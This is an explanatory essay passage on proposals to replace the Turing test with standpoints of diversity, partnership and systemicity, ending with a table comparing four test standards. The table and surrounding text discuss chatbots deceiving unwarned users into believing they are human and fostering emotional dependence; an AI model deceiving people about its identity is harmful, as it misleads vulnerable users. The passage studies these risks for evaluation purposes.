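
In August 2026 a group of researchers proposed that we stop judging AI by how well it imitates, matches or replaces people. José Hernández-Orallo, Katherine Collins, Lucy Cheke and four others made the case in the journal *Science*, in an article called "The next Turing tests". According to CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), a summary from a Cambridge research centre, they accept that the Turing test lost its place as a formal benchmark years ago. But they think its focus on human-like intelligence still influences how people talk about artificial general intelligence and superintelligence. They suggest three standpoints for evaluating AI instead:

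- **Diversity:** whether a system has the right mix of strengths and weaknesses for a particular role, instead of how far it has climbed a single ladder towards human intelligence.
- **Partnership:** whether working with the system leaves people more capable over the long term, or makes them dependent and costs them their skills.
- **Systemicity:** whether using the system benefits society as a whole, including people who never use it.

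Three of the authors had helped organise King's E-Lab's *The Next Turing Tests*, a Cambridge conference on the same theme. King's E-Lab's *Imitation and Intelligence* reports that James Manyika of Google said in his keynote there, "We've passed the Turing test, now what?" The psychologist Alison Gopnik told the conference that there is no such thing as general intelligence, only trade-offs between abilities. If she is right, French's islanders were wrong to look for one test of flying, and the "diversity" standpoint makes good sense.

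People at the conference didn't all want the same replacement for the Turing test. In *From Imitation to Insight*, Villegas Moreno, Calcagno and Broestl call for tests of how a system learns under constraints and of the processes behind its behaviour. Such tests would help with Block's worry about how a machine produces its replies, but would do little to answer questions about its effects on people.

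The standpoints in the *Science* article are better suited to those questions. A Turing test is no use for studying a man who has used a companion app for a year and has always known that it is software, since nothing is being passed off as human. From the standpoint of partnership, researchers would ask whether he now sees his friends more or less often, and whether he finds it harder to put up with people who disagree with him. From the standpoint of systemicity, they would also ask what happens to a dating site when thousands of its members turn to such apps or use them to write their messages.

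But these standpoints are not yet tests, because they have no agreed measurement or pass mark, and people who disagree about what is good for society will disagree about the results. They also don't replace the Turing test. A bank or a dating site still needs to know whether a chatbot can pass for a human, which is the one thing a Turing test measures directly, however well or badly the chatbot scores on partnership.

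### Four standards compared

The long test with ordinary judges is the hardest standard to assess, because researchers have usually changed several things at once. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) compares a simple test with an enhanced one in which people use two chats, and concludes that AI can easily deceive people in the simple version, while more structured tests reveal more. The enhanced test also had other safeguards, so the comparison doesn't show the effect of extra time alone.

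The standard in the last row of the table has no judges, so "pass" there means a substantial number of users believe the chatbot is a person.

| Standard | What a pass would show | What a fail would show |
|---|---|---|
| Short lay test: a few minutes with ordinary judges | The machine can pass for a stranger in a brief chat, even with people who are looking for a machine. It may have done so mainly by its style, so this is weak evidence of intelligence. | The machine gives itself away quickly with these instructions. Different instructions might change the result, and it may still deceive people who have had no warning. |
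| Long lay test: an hour or more with ordinary judges | The machine can also keep up a character and a life story. If the questions were varied, it isn't looking up whole conversations. An expert might still expose it. | Ordinary people notice something wrong if they have enough time. The machine may still deceive them in shorter conversations. |
| Expert panel for hours, with judges trying to expose the machine | The machine has a very wide range of human conversational abilities, which is strong evidence of intelligence, and it could probably deceive almost anyone. This doesn't show that it is conscious, honest or reliable. | Experts can tell the machine from a human. It may lack some ability, know too much, or refuse to pretend. This is no evidence that it is safe. |
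| Unwarned people in ordinary use | People like these are at real risk of identity deception. The machine need not be intelligent, as ELIZA showed. | Few of these people mistake the machine for a human. This is reassuring about identity deception only if the study included the most vulnerable users, and it doesn't rule out bad advice or emotional dependence. |
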